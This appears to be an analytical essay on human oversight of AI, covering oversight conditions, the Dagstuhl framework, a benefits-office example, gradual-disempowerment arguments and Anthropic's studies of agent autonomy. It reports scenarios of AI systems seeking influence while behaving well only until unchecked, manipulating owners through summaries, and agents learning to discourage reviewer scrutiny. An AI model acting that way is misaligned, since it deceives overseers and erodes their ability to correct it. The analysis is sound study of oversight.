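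The opposite case, an effective overseer without tracking, is harder to construct. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count operators as part of the system, so a classifier that looks for snow and an attentive person who corrects every mislabelled husky would together track the right thing. In practice, the accounts differ in timing. People who favour a human over the loop, who sets limits in advance, can appeal to tracking and tracing, while the four conditions are the relevant test for anyone who relies on a reviewer to catch errors as they happen.

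Kozlovski objects that the tracking condition assumes the relevant reasons will determine an answer once a system has identified and weighed them, when often they don't. Someone choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist may find that neither is better, but that they aren't equally good. Later writers have proposed that designers restrict a system to certain kinds of reasons, or rank reasons so that, for example, safety overrides a driver's wish to steer the car. Kozlovski replies that such cases can still arise under these restrictions. The meal-kit company in the previous section had the same difficulty, since its agent could not have worked out from the company's reasons how to trade this quarter's profit against next year's subscribers. A system could therefore respond to all its owners' reasons and still make a decision that they have not made themselves.

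### The Dagstuhl framework

In the summer of 2025, researchers from several disciplines met for a week at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, to try to agree on what oversight is. The seminar report, *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), adopts the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues, several of whom attended. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) develops the seminar's discussions into a framework.

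They define oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. For oversight to be deliberate, somebody has to give people the role, train them for it and fit it into the organisation. The seminar did not count a patient who talks to a mental-health chatbot as its overseer. By the same standard, it is doubtful that a programmer who installs a coding agent and starts clicking "approve" is overseeing it.

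Gaube and colleagues distinguish a task from its oversight, and divide oversight into at least three layers. In their main example, an AI tool looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist who corrects the tool's report on a particular patient provides real-time oversight. A developer who notices over many scans that the tool's accuracy is drifting, and retrains it, provides systemic oversight. A compliance officer who uses patient reports to order such retraining provides compliance oversight. These are roles, so one person can hold several. The radiologist both uses the tool and oversees it, a combination that Baum and Laux distrust.

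For each layer, the framework breaks the four conditions into more practical questions. Do the overseers get the right information, notice what matters in it, and interpret it correctly? Do they have the skill, permission and willingness to act? Is there an intervention that would work in time and without unacceptable losses? These questions help to locate a failure so that it can be repaired, since a warning that arrives too late needs a different fix from one that the overseer can't understand.

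Gaube and colleagues judge the effectiveness of oversight by whether it makes harms rarer and less severe. The least demanding way to achieve this is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. Error detection is more demanding because the person has to notice failures that the system does not report. The most demanding is synergy, in which the person and system together do better than either would alone.

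An example shows why it matters which of these an organisation measures. Suppose the tool reads 1,000 scans and gets 20 wrong. A radiologist reviews them all, corrects 12 of the errors, and wrongly overrules 5 correct readings. The radiologist has caught 60 per cent of the tool's errors, but the total has fallen by only 35 per cent, from 20 to 13, because 8 old errors remain and 5 new ones have been added. If the same radiologist would have made only 10 errors without the tool, there is no synergy, and the hospital should switch the tool off. The seminar's working group on evaluation therefore proposed comparing an AI system's performance with and without oversight. It also proposed measuring costs, the overseers' knowledge and mental load, and the time they take to resolve a problem.

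The framework includes a template for describing an oversight arrangement, which Gaube and colleagues filled in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, this revealed a risk that two official overseers would each leave the work to the other. The exercise tested whether people could complete the template and learn from it, but nobody has yet shown that organisations which use it suffer fewer harms.

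### Remedies for developers and employers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi agree that oversight depends on certain conditions and add that these weaken over time. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer." People who supervise capable systems have little to do, so they lose attention and later skill. They also describe a feedback loop. If developers train an agent on its users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent may learn to write smooth summaries that discourage scrutiny.

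They ask developers to add friction at chosen moments. A program could make reviewers record their own view before it reveals the agent's, or let them decide whether to see the agent's answer at all. Before a consequential step, it could ask reviewers what assumption their approval rests on, or offer several options instead of one to accept or reject. They also want displays that restore situation awareness, meaning an understanding of what is happening and what it implies. An agent might finish a logical unit of work and then show all the related changes together, so the reviewer can judge them as a whole. Automatic checks would handle whatever needs no judgement.

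Mitchell and colleagues recommend that employers give reviewers breaks, schedule them in shifts, and rotate them between tasks or between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. They also recommend that staff regularly do the underlying work without AI, so that somebody still knows how to do it. They say employers should drop output targets that discourage scrutiny and should not appoint overseers who gain from approval. Employers can also plant known errors in an agent's output and give reviewers who miss them a rest or more training.

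The evidence for these measures is uneven. Making people think about a case before they decide is among the better supported. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021 and found that it reduced overreliance on AI, although people liked the system less. Sterz and colleagues cite a 2008 study in support of training that exposes people to a system's errors, but note that the benefits of training look inconsistent across the literature. The evidence for watching for reviewers who stop objecting comes from studies of fatigue among clinicians who receive repeated computer alerts, so it applies to AI agents only by analogy.

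Mitchell and colleagues draw on earlier work about automation to support rotation and unassisted practice, and report no trial with people who supervise agents. Some of their proposals are new and untried, such as checking whether reviewers ask for more information as the stakes rise. They end their position paper by asking others to evaluate the proposals. They acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, which a manager could use for other purposes, and that a measure of good reviewing may become less reliable once people try to score well on it.

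### Eighty recommendations a day

A hypothetical benefits office shows how the conditions work together. An AI system recommends granting or refusing each claim, and a caseworker must confirm or overrule it. The caseworker receives 80 recommendations a day, and the office expects a decision on all of them by evening. If messages, short breaks and a team meeting take up an hour of a seven-and-a-half-hour day, 390 minutes remain, or just under 4.9 minutes per claim.

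If reading a file properly, with its payslips, letters and medical notes, takes 15 minutes, eighty files would take 20 hours. The caseworker could read 22 files properly and give the other 58 a minute each, which comes to 388 minutes. If the system is wrong about 4 claims in 80 and nothing distinguishes them from the rest, the 22 files will contain 1.1 of the errors on average. Most days, about three people get a wrong decision that the caseworker signed after looking at the file for a minute.

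The caseworker keeps most of their causal power, because they can overrule any recommendation and change the decision. But if the office requires a written justification that takes 20 minutes, each disagreement uses up the time for four other claims. This makes overruling unattractive, but it doesn't make it a pseudo-option.

The caseworker lacks epistemic access for at least the 58 claims that get a minute each. Even the careful readings suffer if the recommendation is already on the screen, since people who have seen an answer tend to notice the evidence that agrees with it. The caseworker's self-control is probably adequate at nine in the morning but doubtful by four. The caseworker may have excellent intentions, but the target rewards agreement and the justification form penalises dissent. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after an override may let a recommendation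 stand when they have no good explanation ready. An inspector who asked only whether staff can overrule the system would learn that they can, but would miss these problems.

The arrangement may also fail on tracking and tracing. For example, the system might treat missing payslips as a sign of fraud when a claimant has none because she spent the spring in hospital. The office has a reason to refuse dishonest claims, but the system is responding to missing paperwork, much as the classifier responded to snow. There may also be nobody who both understands this weakness and knows that the decisions are theirs. The supplier's engineers might know about the weakness but assume that caseworkers make the decisions, while the caseworkers who sign them have never heard of it.

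Other layers of oversight could make up for some of this. An analyst who compared thousands of refusals might discover the problem with payslips, which no caseworker would see from single files, and have the supplier correct it. That would protect later claimants, but the woman who was in hospital would still need a way to tell someone. The four conditions concern the overseer and do not cover this. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, criticises writing on oversight for this emphasis, and asks whether the person subject to a decision can understand it, question it and help to reshape it. The woman's phone call would also be the easiest way for the caseworker to learn the missing fact.

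Friction alone would make matters worse. If the software made the caseworker spend two minutes writing down a view before it showed the recommendation, less than three minutes would remain for everything else. Rotating caseworkers would help with tiredness but would not give them more time per file. The office has to reduce the number of files each caseworker handles, either by hiring more people or by sending fewer claims for review.

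Suppose 60 of the 80 recommendations are to grant and 20 are to refuse. The office could let the grants take effect automatically, check a sample of them later, and send only the refusals to the caseworker, who would have 19.5 minutes for each. Reading all 20 properly takes 300 minutes, which leaves time for four written justifications. The caseworker would review a quarter as many decisions before they took effect, but would have far more authority over them. The office would pay some claims it should have refused, and it would have to absorb that loss rather than reclaim the money years later from people who did nothing wrong.

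### Whether any workplace qualifies

A manager might object that no real office meets these conditions, because staff are always short of time, nobody fully understands the software, and every employer has targets. Applied strictly, the conditions would mean that people lack real authority in nearly every use of AI that involves them, and in much of ordinary management.

Part of the answer is that the conditions need not be met perfectly. Sterz and colleagues require each condition to be met only as far as the setting demands. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) wants formal, fail-safe oversight where automated decisions put people's rights at high risk, but accepts lighter arrangements elsewhere. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that people need not review every action if permissions and automatic checks keep the system within limits that people can assess. The redesigned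 benefits office could plausibly be good enough, even with its imperfections.

This answer doesn't cover high-stakes uses in which no affordable redesign gives reviewers enough time or information. Gaube and colleagues list what to do in such cases as an open question. Ben Green takes a firmer position in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He concludes from research on how people use algorithms that such policies give governments a false sense of security, legitimise flawed systems, and let agencies and suppliers shift the blame onto low-level staff. He proposes institutional oversight instead, and wants evidence that people can oversee a system before an agency relies on them. On this view, an office should not deploy a system that is safe only with an effective overseer if it can't provide one.

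That reply is sound when the overseer was the justification for using the system. An agency that calls its software too error-prone to decide alone cannot justify using it by relying on a caseworker who has 4.9 minutes per file. But the reply does not show that refusing to deploy is always best for claimants, since the old process may have been slower and made more mistakes. If the software is better than the old process even when nobody reviews it, the agency could still defend using it as an automated system, provided that it offers audits and appeals, accepts liability for errors, and stops presenting the result as a caseworker's decision. This defence is weaker where people have a claim to a human judgement whatever the error rates, as many believe they do when the state takes away their income.

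Sterz and colleagues warn against giving up on human oversight too quickly, since operators have caught machine errors in some studies. The caseworker can do little about any of this. Like van den Hoven's pilot, they could check on the first morning whether the job allows them to do their duty and report that it doesn't, but they cannot lower the target. If the manager who can lower it has heard the report, knows what the system gets wrong and keeps the target at 80, then responsibility for the wrongful refusals traces back to the manager, regardless of whose name is on the letters.

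## The view that machines may produce most wealth without human direction

The benefits office in the previous section still needed caseworkers, at least to sign the letters, and its claimants could telephone, complain and vote. Some researchers ask what would happen to human authority if offices, factories and governments needed hardly any people. They think people could lose their say over whole economies even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked.

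Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of this view in *Gradual Disempowerment*. The title is now the usual name for the slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as machines replace people in them. Managers, ministers and customers each choose the machine because it is better or cheaper, and the effects of their choices add up. This differs from more familiar stories of AI catastrophe, in which a system suddenly seizes power.

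### From useful machines to powerless people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the view that today's economies, states and cultures are fairly well "aligned" with people, meaning that they broadly reward and produce what people want. The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, endorses nearly all of the paper but thinks this view is generous, since institutions often serve people badly and survive because there is so much surplus to waste. The paper's argument depends only on the weaker premise that institutions treat people better than they would if they had no use for people.

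People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also influence them by taking part, because the systems run on human labour and thought. A government that wants troops to fire on a crowd needs soldiers willing to shoot, and a company that wants to hide a leaking waste tank needs engineers who keep quiet. Some soldiers and engineers refuse, although they have no formal veto. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate this kind of influence because no society has ever been without it.

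If machines do the work, people lose the influence they had by doing it, and their deliberate influence through voting and buying weakens too. Politicians have more reason to listen to voters who can strike, and shops respond to people's tastes only when those people have an income. Machines may also follow bad incentives more thoroughly than people do. Suppose a lender earns more when borrowers misunderstand its fees. Human staff may exploit this half-heartedly because they are busy or embarrassed, but an AI system whose only goal is revenue could try ten thousand wordings of the contract and keep the most confusing one.

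Kulveit and colleagues then argue that losses in one system spread to the others, and that if enough systems go wrong together, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes. They call this an existential catastrophe because they expect it to be global and permanent, and because people who command no resources may eventually be unable to feed themselves.

The early steps of this argument are stronger than the last one. Employers plainly have more reason to look after workers they need, but people can sometimes regain lost influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats permanence as a separate requirement, met only if people lose both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the objectives, the rules and the delegate's powers. Evidence that institutions will need people less does not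 show that people will lose that ability.

### The economy, culture and the state

In the economy, people matter mainly as workers and buyers. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, expects the shift to a machine economy to be pleasant at first. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025, he described people enjoying luxury apartments, perhaps for a long time, while the machine economy kept growing around them. Trouble would start when a basic resource, such as land or energy, became scarce again. A family's acre could then support so much machine activity that others would come to see the family's use of it as wasteful, and the family's income might not keep up with the cost of staying there.

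Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while their share of influence falls, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet their needs. Suppose an economy produces goods worth 100 units a year and households buy 70 of them. Later it produces 1,400 and households buy 140. The households have twice as much as before and may not feel that anything has gone wrong, but they now choose 10% of what the economy makes, down from 70%.

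Culture has so far needed human authors and audiences. A song, a rumour or a religion had to appeal to people to spread, and one that quickly ruined its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems write much of what people read, and read much of what other AI systems write, ideas can spread without suiting people at all. Kulveit and colleagues also list companionship as a role in which machines may outcompete people. Someone whose closest friend is a machine may well take their opinions from it.

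States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Duvenaud argues that liberal democracy spread because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power built stronger economies and armies than their rivals. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he told Wiblin. A government that taxes machines, fights with drones and drafts its laws with AI has less to lose by ignoring its people. Duvenaud expects politicians to promise to keep humans in the loop and then fail to do so, because competition with other countries will make it hard to slow down.

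Losses in one of these domains can weaken people's ability to defend themselves in another. Imagine a country whose haulage companies replace 200,000 drivers with software. The drivers ask parliament for a law that puts a person in every cab. But their union has lost its dues and can no longer stop deliveries by striking. The treasury now depends on taxing the haulage companies, which warn that the law would drive them abroad. The companies also pay for large numbers of polished articles and videos, mostly written by AI, that present the law as a tax on food. The drivers can still vote, but they have lost the money, the bargaining power and much of the public sympathy that once helped them influence parliament.

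Protecting people in one system, even successfully, shifts the burden to another. If the state replaces drivers' lost wages with a monthly payment, the drivers are no poorer, but they now depend on whoever controls the state. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* says that specialists in one system often mistakenly assume that another system, which they understand less well, will solve the problem. Economists may rely on governments to redistribute income, while political scientists rely on prosperity to preserve voters' power.

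Influence in one domain can also protect influence in another. Voters who still control parliament can tax the haulage companies, and people with money can pay for newspapers that take their side. Since people start with a good deal of influence in all three domains, the links between them could just as well keep that influence stable. Kulveit and colleagues show how a decline could reinforce itself, but they don't establish how large the first loss would have to be to start one.

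### Who works, who owns and who decides

The phrase "without human direction" conflates the questions of who does the work, who owns the proceeds, and who decides what is made. Different people can already fill these roles. A retired teacher with a pension fund owns a small share of a thousand companies without working for them or deciding what they do. A hired manager may decide a great deal without owning any of the company. Customers can end a product's production by no longer buying it, although they neither work for the company nor own it.

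Machines could therefore do all the work while people owned everything and chose what to make. Narayanan and Kapoor hope for something like this, with people making decisions and AI carrying them out. People could also keep owning everything but decide very little, which is the main concern for anyone asking whether humans keep real authority. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people tend to lose work, ownership and control over decisions together, because people who do no work find it harder to influence decisions, and people who influence no decisions may eventually lose their property. Both steps in this argument are predictions, and either could be wrong.

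A hypothetical company makes cardboard boxes with no employees. An AI system runs it, buying paper from an automated mill and electricity from an automated trader, and selling most of the boxes to automated warehouses. The system signs 30,000 contracts a quarter. Pension funds own the shares. Five human directors meet for three hours every quarter, read a summary the system has written, and approve it. If they spent the whole meeting on contracts, at a minute each, they would get through 180, or 0.6 per cent.

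The directors keep real authority over some things. The company made a profit of £5 million last quarter, and they can decide whether to pay it to the pension funds or let the system spend it on new machines. They can forbid sales to tobacco companies, and the system will obey. They can also order it to keep making cheap boxes for people moving house, although this costs £1 million a quarter. They can maintain that order as long as the shareholders tolerate a profit of £4 million.

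The directors' authority over other matters is nominal. Suppose the paper mill begins to take twice as much water from a river in a dry valley. The directors would object if they knew, but their summary covers prices, volumes and profit, and the mill's water supply doesn't affect any of these yet. They lack what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access. They could regain it by demanding a report on suppliers' water use or hiring an independent auditor, but someone would first have to think of doing so.

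The directors could not use some of their rights without losing the company's business. For example, they may insist on approving every contract above £100,000 themselves. But the warehouses' agents compare offers within seconds and won't wait three days for a director to answer an email, so the orders go to a competitor. One board can't solve this by being more conscientious, but a law that imposed the same delay on every box company could, provided that foreign companies could not take the trade.

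The directors could also close the company, and the warehouses would get their boxes elsewhere. But closing the whole network of such companies would stop deliveries of food and medicine. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares this dependence to society's dependence on a power grid, which nobody can switch off without causing immense harm.

The board of a traditional company also sees only summaries, as the box company's does. But a traditional company has buyers, drivers and accountants too, some of whom would hear about the river and might complain to a manager, tell a journalist or resign. When the last of them leaves, the directors keep their formal powers, but the company has lost most of the people who could have told them when to use those powers. This is a small-scale example of what Kulveit and colleagues mean by influence that people have merely by taking part.

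### Earlier versions by Christiano and Critch

Before Kulveit and colleagues, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a related argument in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. The essay begins by rejecting the scenario of a malicious machine that takes its creators by surprise. Christiano thought that machine learning would make it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure quickly, and would help less with goals that they can't. In his example, a system can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help Bob work out whether he should.

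The gap then widens across society. Police forces reduce reported crime, eventually by suppressing complaints. Investors nominally own increasingly profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, but advisers manipulate them into believing they have succeeded. Christiano listed "increasing my wealth on paper" as an easy goal and effective control over resources as a hard one. The box company's directors would be in the same position as these investors if their system chose what to put in the summary based on which summaries they approved fastest.

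Christiano added a second part, in which some trained systems seek influence for its own sake and behave well only until they no longer have to. In this scenario, military leaders eventually issue an order and find that nobody carries it out. Both parts describe what happens if developers fail to make AI systems try to do what their users intend. Kulveit and colleagues think that solving that problem would not be enough.

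Their account is closer to the one AI researcher Andrew Critch gave in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Critch imagines software that helps managers make profitable decisions and soon does nearly all of their work. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies make deals faster and come to trade mainly with one another, in a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Goods become cheap and plentiful, so courts and regulators can't find any injured consumers to act for. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve humanity or only appease it. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

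Critch retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version software replaces engineers before managers, and in another the banks keep up by automating themselves. He calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process" because it tends towards the same result no matter who carries out which step. He compares it to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. It doesn't matter who is in front, and if one of them stops at a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so persuading or replacing one friend won't change where the group eats.

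A shorter story by Critch describes two countries that deter each other with systems that detect attacks. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically, and a malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. In the other, officers watch the screens and have public orders to retaliate if the screens show an attack. The malfunction misleads one team, and the war happens anyway. The officers make the decision, but their information and orders already determine what it will be.

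Critch chose how these stories end, so they can show that a bad outcome does not require a villain, but not how likely that outcome is. The officers in the second version could have doubted their screens, as real officers might.

### Whether owners can still give orders

The economist Tyler Cowen, whom thezvi quotes, called the paper one of the smarter arguments he had seen but remained unconvinced. He doubts that humans were ever in control, and argues that machines can't take control of history from anyone because no person or committee has ever steered it. thezvi replies that people's preferences, though they counted unequally, have still shaped events more than anything else, because every powerful organisation needed people's cooperation.

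Cowen's objection about ownership is harder to answer. If people own the AI systems, the profits go to people, and he sees no reason why humans in general should lose power. Wiblin put much the same point to Duvenaud, who replied that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the wealth it created. He added that kings who once had absolute power became figureheads. Duvenaud admitted that he had no conclusive argument, and that people might go on collecting a small rent forever.

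Neither comparison fits well. The aristocrats lost ground to factory owners, who were also human, and English kings did not simply drift into a ceremonial role, since Parliament's side beheaded Charles I in 1649 and James II fled abroad in 1688. The comparisons do show that owners depend on courts, police and officials to enforce their legal rights. If machines do those jobs too, the owners need some way to make the machines obey.

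According to thezvi, competition will take control away from owners even if nobody disputes what they own. An owner who insists on making decisions will lose to one who gives an AI system a goal and lets it work without supervision, so each owner steps aside. This is plausible for decisions that must be fast, as with the box company's contracts, but less plausible for profits. Suppose that wholly autonomous companies reinvest everything they earn, while human-owned ones reinvest 95 per cent and pay out the rest for their owners to live on. If growth is proportional to reinvestment, the human-owned companies will have grown 79-fold by the time the autonomous ones have grown a hundredfold, which leaves them only about a fifth smaller. Companies that support people would therefore fall behind slowly, and owners who noticed would have a long time to react.

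Owners can also step aside without giving up command. An owner who sets a goal, watches the results and can change the goal is a human over the loop. The ownership objection therefore succeeds as long as owners can find out what their companies do and revise their instructions. However, it shows only that owners keep control. If a few thousand shareholders directed the machines, the claim that humanity has lost control would be false, but everyone else would have no say.

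### Whether AI could advise and represent people

If AI systems are as capable as this view supposes, people could ask them for help. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a gradual problem leaves time to understand it and respond, with powerful AI to assist. By contrast, people may notice a sudden takeover too late. A commenter on thezvi's essay on the forum LessWrong says that gradual disempowerment is exactly the kind of problem that corrigible AI (roughly, AI that lets people correct it) would solve. If the box company's system were corrigible, it would have mentioned the river.

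Kulveit and colleagues agree in part. They suggest AI delegates that would argue faithfully for people's interests and could keep up with the machines on the other side. But they deny that it is enough to make each system faithful to its own user. For example, the boards of ten competing box companies might each ask an honest adviser whether to slow down so that people can check the contracts. Every adviser would correctly reply that all ten would be better off if they all slowed down, but that a company that did so alone would lose its customers, so none of them would slow down. Advisers could help the ten companies negotiate an agreement, which boards can't easily do today, but someone would still have to enforce it.

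It also matters whom an AI adviser serves. A ministry's AI system may serve the ministry well without helping a citizen who is suing the ministry. Even a personal adviser can leave someone with less authority than before. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that deferring to an AI system is not harmful in itself, but becomes disempowering when it leads to a distorted picture of reality or to value judgements that are not really the person's own. The paper also predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. For some time, then, people who lose influence may lose it to other people with better AI assistants.

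thezvi thinks that asking a well-aligned AI system how to prevent gradual disempowerment "could work", but he worries that people might take irreversible steps before they ask.

### Whether consumers still direct demand

Companies have to sell to somebody, but the buyer at the end of the chain does not have to be human. The box company sells to warehouses, which serve shops, which serve households. Automated companies can also invest in their own growth by buying machines, energy and land from one another, and no household has to want the result. In the example with 1,400 units of output, households direct the tenth that they buy, and the rest serves other purposes.

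The owners again determine whose purposes those are. If pension savers prefer consumption to growth, and their funds can make companies pay dividends, more of the output will go to households. So consumers' power depends partly on ownership, and for people who own nothing it depends on wages or state payments. Christiano also warns that companies can make money by manipulating customers, who then direct production towards whatever the companies have taught them to want. Advertisers did this long before AI. The objection that consumers direct production holds best for products people can judge for themselves, such as a box that falls apart.

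### Whether people would resist

A society might also refuse to let this happen. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for taking technological progress for granted and showing a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The feedback loops in these scenarios only make things worse, but real societies also slow or reverse trends through political movements, conflict and changes of mind. Jedlička adopts the view that an invention makes a change possible but people decide whether to go through with it.

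Jedlička thinks the most consequential disruptions may come from people anticipating advanced AI as well as from AI itself. When customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. In the same way, people who believe that AI will make them unnecessary may organise against it years before it could do so. Jedlička calls a sudden break of this kind a "social singularity".

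This is a fair criticism of the paper's confidence, though it does not show that resistance would win. Duvenaud expects much conflict. He told Wiblin that if 30 or 40 per cent of people had no job and endless time to protest, a state that allowed today's freedoms would collapse, so governments would restrict those freedoms. Wiblin saw a tension in this, since the same people seem to be losing their power and becoming more troublesome than ever. Duvenaud replied that the trouble would provoke the crackdown.

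Much then depends on when people resist. Drivers who strike while the shops still need them can win concessions that they could not win later. Jedlička's movements would have to form early, and people may misjudge how early because of the word "gradual". According to thezvi, the commentator Benjamin Todd thinks the process could take as little as five to ten years, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect economic change to take decades. Decades would leave several elections in which to respond, while five to ten years would leave perhaps one or two.

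Kulveit and colleagues list responses including a progressive tax on revenue from AI, compulsory human oversight of key decisions, and limits on what AI systems may own, but they emphasise that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan. Compulsory oversight could easily repeat the caseworker's problem on a national scale. thezvi questions the use of overseers who know that they can't judge the decisions well and that their employers will replace them if they slow things down.

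*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the proposal more specific by recommending a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. It urges governments to pass the tax before they lose their incentive to care for citizens. Passing it early would help, but a government that no longer needed its citizens could repeal the tax, or keep collecting it and spend the money on something else, so citizens would still need a way to stop the government from doing either.

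## How much do people still direct the AI they use?

The arguments about gradual disempowerment are predictions, but records of real use can show how many decisions people have already handed to machines. Most of these records come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both companies were studying their own products or staff, which could bias the results in more than one direction. A company that sells agents gains when customers believe that agents do a lot of work, and also when customers and regulators believe that people remain in charge. It also chooses which figures to publish, and it sees only people who use its products.

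Privacy rules keep Anthropic's researchers from reading most of the conversations they study, so a Claude model classifies them. If the model misidentifies who made a decision, it may repeat the error across thousands of similar cases, and a larger sample won't correct it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) describes a Guardian article in which outside researchers questioned the motives behind Anthropic's report on its workforce. The report appeared shortly before a possible stock market listing.

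### Planning and execution in coding sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) is the largest study of who decides what. It covers about 400,000 sessions in which about 235,000 people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic used a model to list the meaningful decisions in each transcript, classify them as planning or execution, and credit each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions settle what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished. Execution decisions settle such things as which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run.

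On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution decisions. The programmer with the failing checkout test makes the main planning decisions if they tell the agent to repair the payment code, leave the test alone and stop when all the tests pass. The agent makes execution decisions when it picks two files to edit and a command to run.

This division of labour fits Narayanan and Kapoor's picture of people deciding what to make while AI makes it. But Claude already made three in ten of the planning decisions, and a share of decisions is a rough measure of authority. Choosing a product counts the same as choosing a test, and a plan that Claude wrote and the user accepted at a glance may count as the user's decision. In an earlier study, Anthropic found that when Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason, at 35 per cent, was to offer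 the user a choice between approaches. The record of those choices looks much the same whether the user thought about the options or always picked the first one.

A typical session had about four exchanges, and Claude took around ten actions after each prompt. It tended to take more actions between prompts when users left the planning to it. Claude took about sixteen actions per prompt when it made more than 80 per cent of the planning decisions, compared with about eight when users made more than 80 per cent of the execution decisions.

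### What expertise adds

The model also rated each user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. An accountant who had never used Python but knew exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce would count as an expert. An expert's prompt typically led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice's.

Experts also succeeded more often. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the model classified the user's aim as achieved and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices reached this standard in 15 per cent of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher did so in 28 to 33 per cent. These figures compare sessions with the same type of work, subject, estimated value, month and broad user occupation. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any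 code 19 per cent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for other users. Working in software made less difference. In sessions that produced code, the verified success rate was 34 per cent for people in software jobs and 29 per cent for people in other jobs.

Anthropic concludes that knowing a subject helps people steer an agent well more than knowing how to code does. This is plausible, but the evidence is partly circular because Anthropic used the model to judge expertise by how users directed the agent: how precisely they framed their directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. The study therefore shows that well-directed sessions succeed more often, but it is weaker evidence that subject knowledge is the cause. Anthropic also could not see whether anyone used the code afterwards.

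A more serious limit here is that the study leaves out non-interactive use, in which software starts the agent and nobody is at the keyboard. Anthropic calls this a substantial share of activity, and other figures suggest that people decide less there. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reports that 52 per cent of the work on Claude's website involved a person working with the model, down from 57 per cent a year earlier, and that in the rest the person handed over the whole task. Anthropic found that handing over the whole task was the dominant pattern where businesses connect Claude directly to their own software.

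### From approving to watching

A person who makes the plan may still pay little attention to how the agent carries it out. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) measured this attention by timing Claude Code's turns. A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened somewhat while the number of users doubled.

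The lengthening was steady, with no jump when Anthropic released a new model. Anthropic infers that it came partly from users who trusted the agent more or gave it more ambitious work. If so, some of the limits on what agents did alone at that time came from people's caution rather than the models' ability.

More experienced users also supervised Claude Code differently. It asks for approval of each action unless the user turns this off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

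These users were moving from being in the loop to being on the loop. Anthropic argues that they had not given up oversight, since somebody who interrupts must be watching. Interruptions do show that someone was watching, but only 32 per cent of them supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17 per cent came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some came from people who already had what they needed. An interruption rate also can't show how many bad actions nobody interrupted. Measuring that takes an experiment with planted dangers. Anthropic also concludes that governments should not require people to approve every action. The data give some support for this, but Anthropic sells agents and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

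Anthropic looked at nearly a million individual tool uses from its business customers. A person appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of those that served the simplest goals, such as editing a line of code, and 67 per cent of those that served complex ones, such as writing a compiler. The true figures are probably lower, because staff checked a sample by hand and found that Claude had sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. One reason people were less involved in complex tasks is that these have too many steps for anyone to approve them all.

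### Six agent hours for every human hour

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August agents at the company were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, gives the ratio in the research division as 19 to one. The count covers only agents that an employee directs. According to 华尔街见闻's Chinese summary, *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, the count excludes groups of agents that run entirely by themselves, and the researchers supplemented their usage logs, calendars and employment records with 17 interviews.

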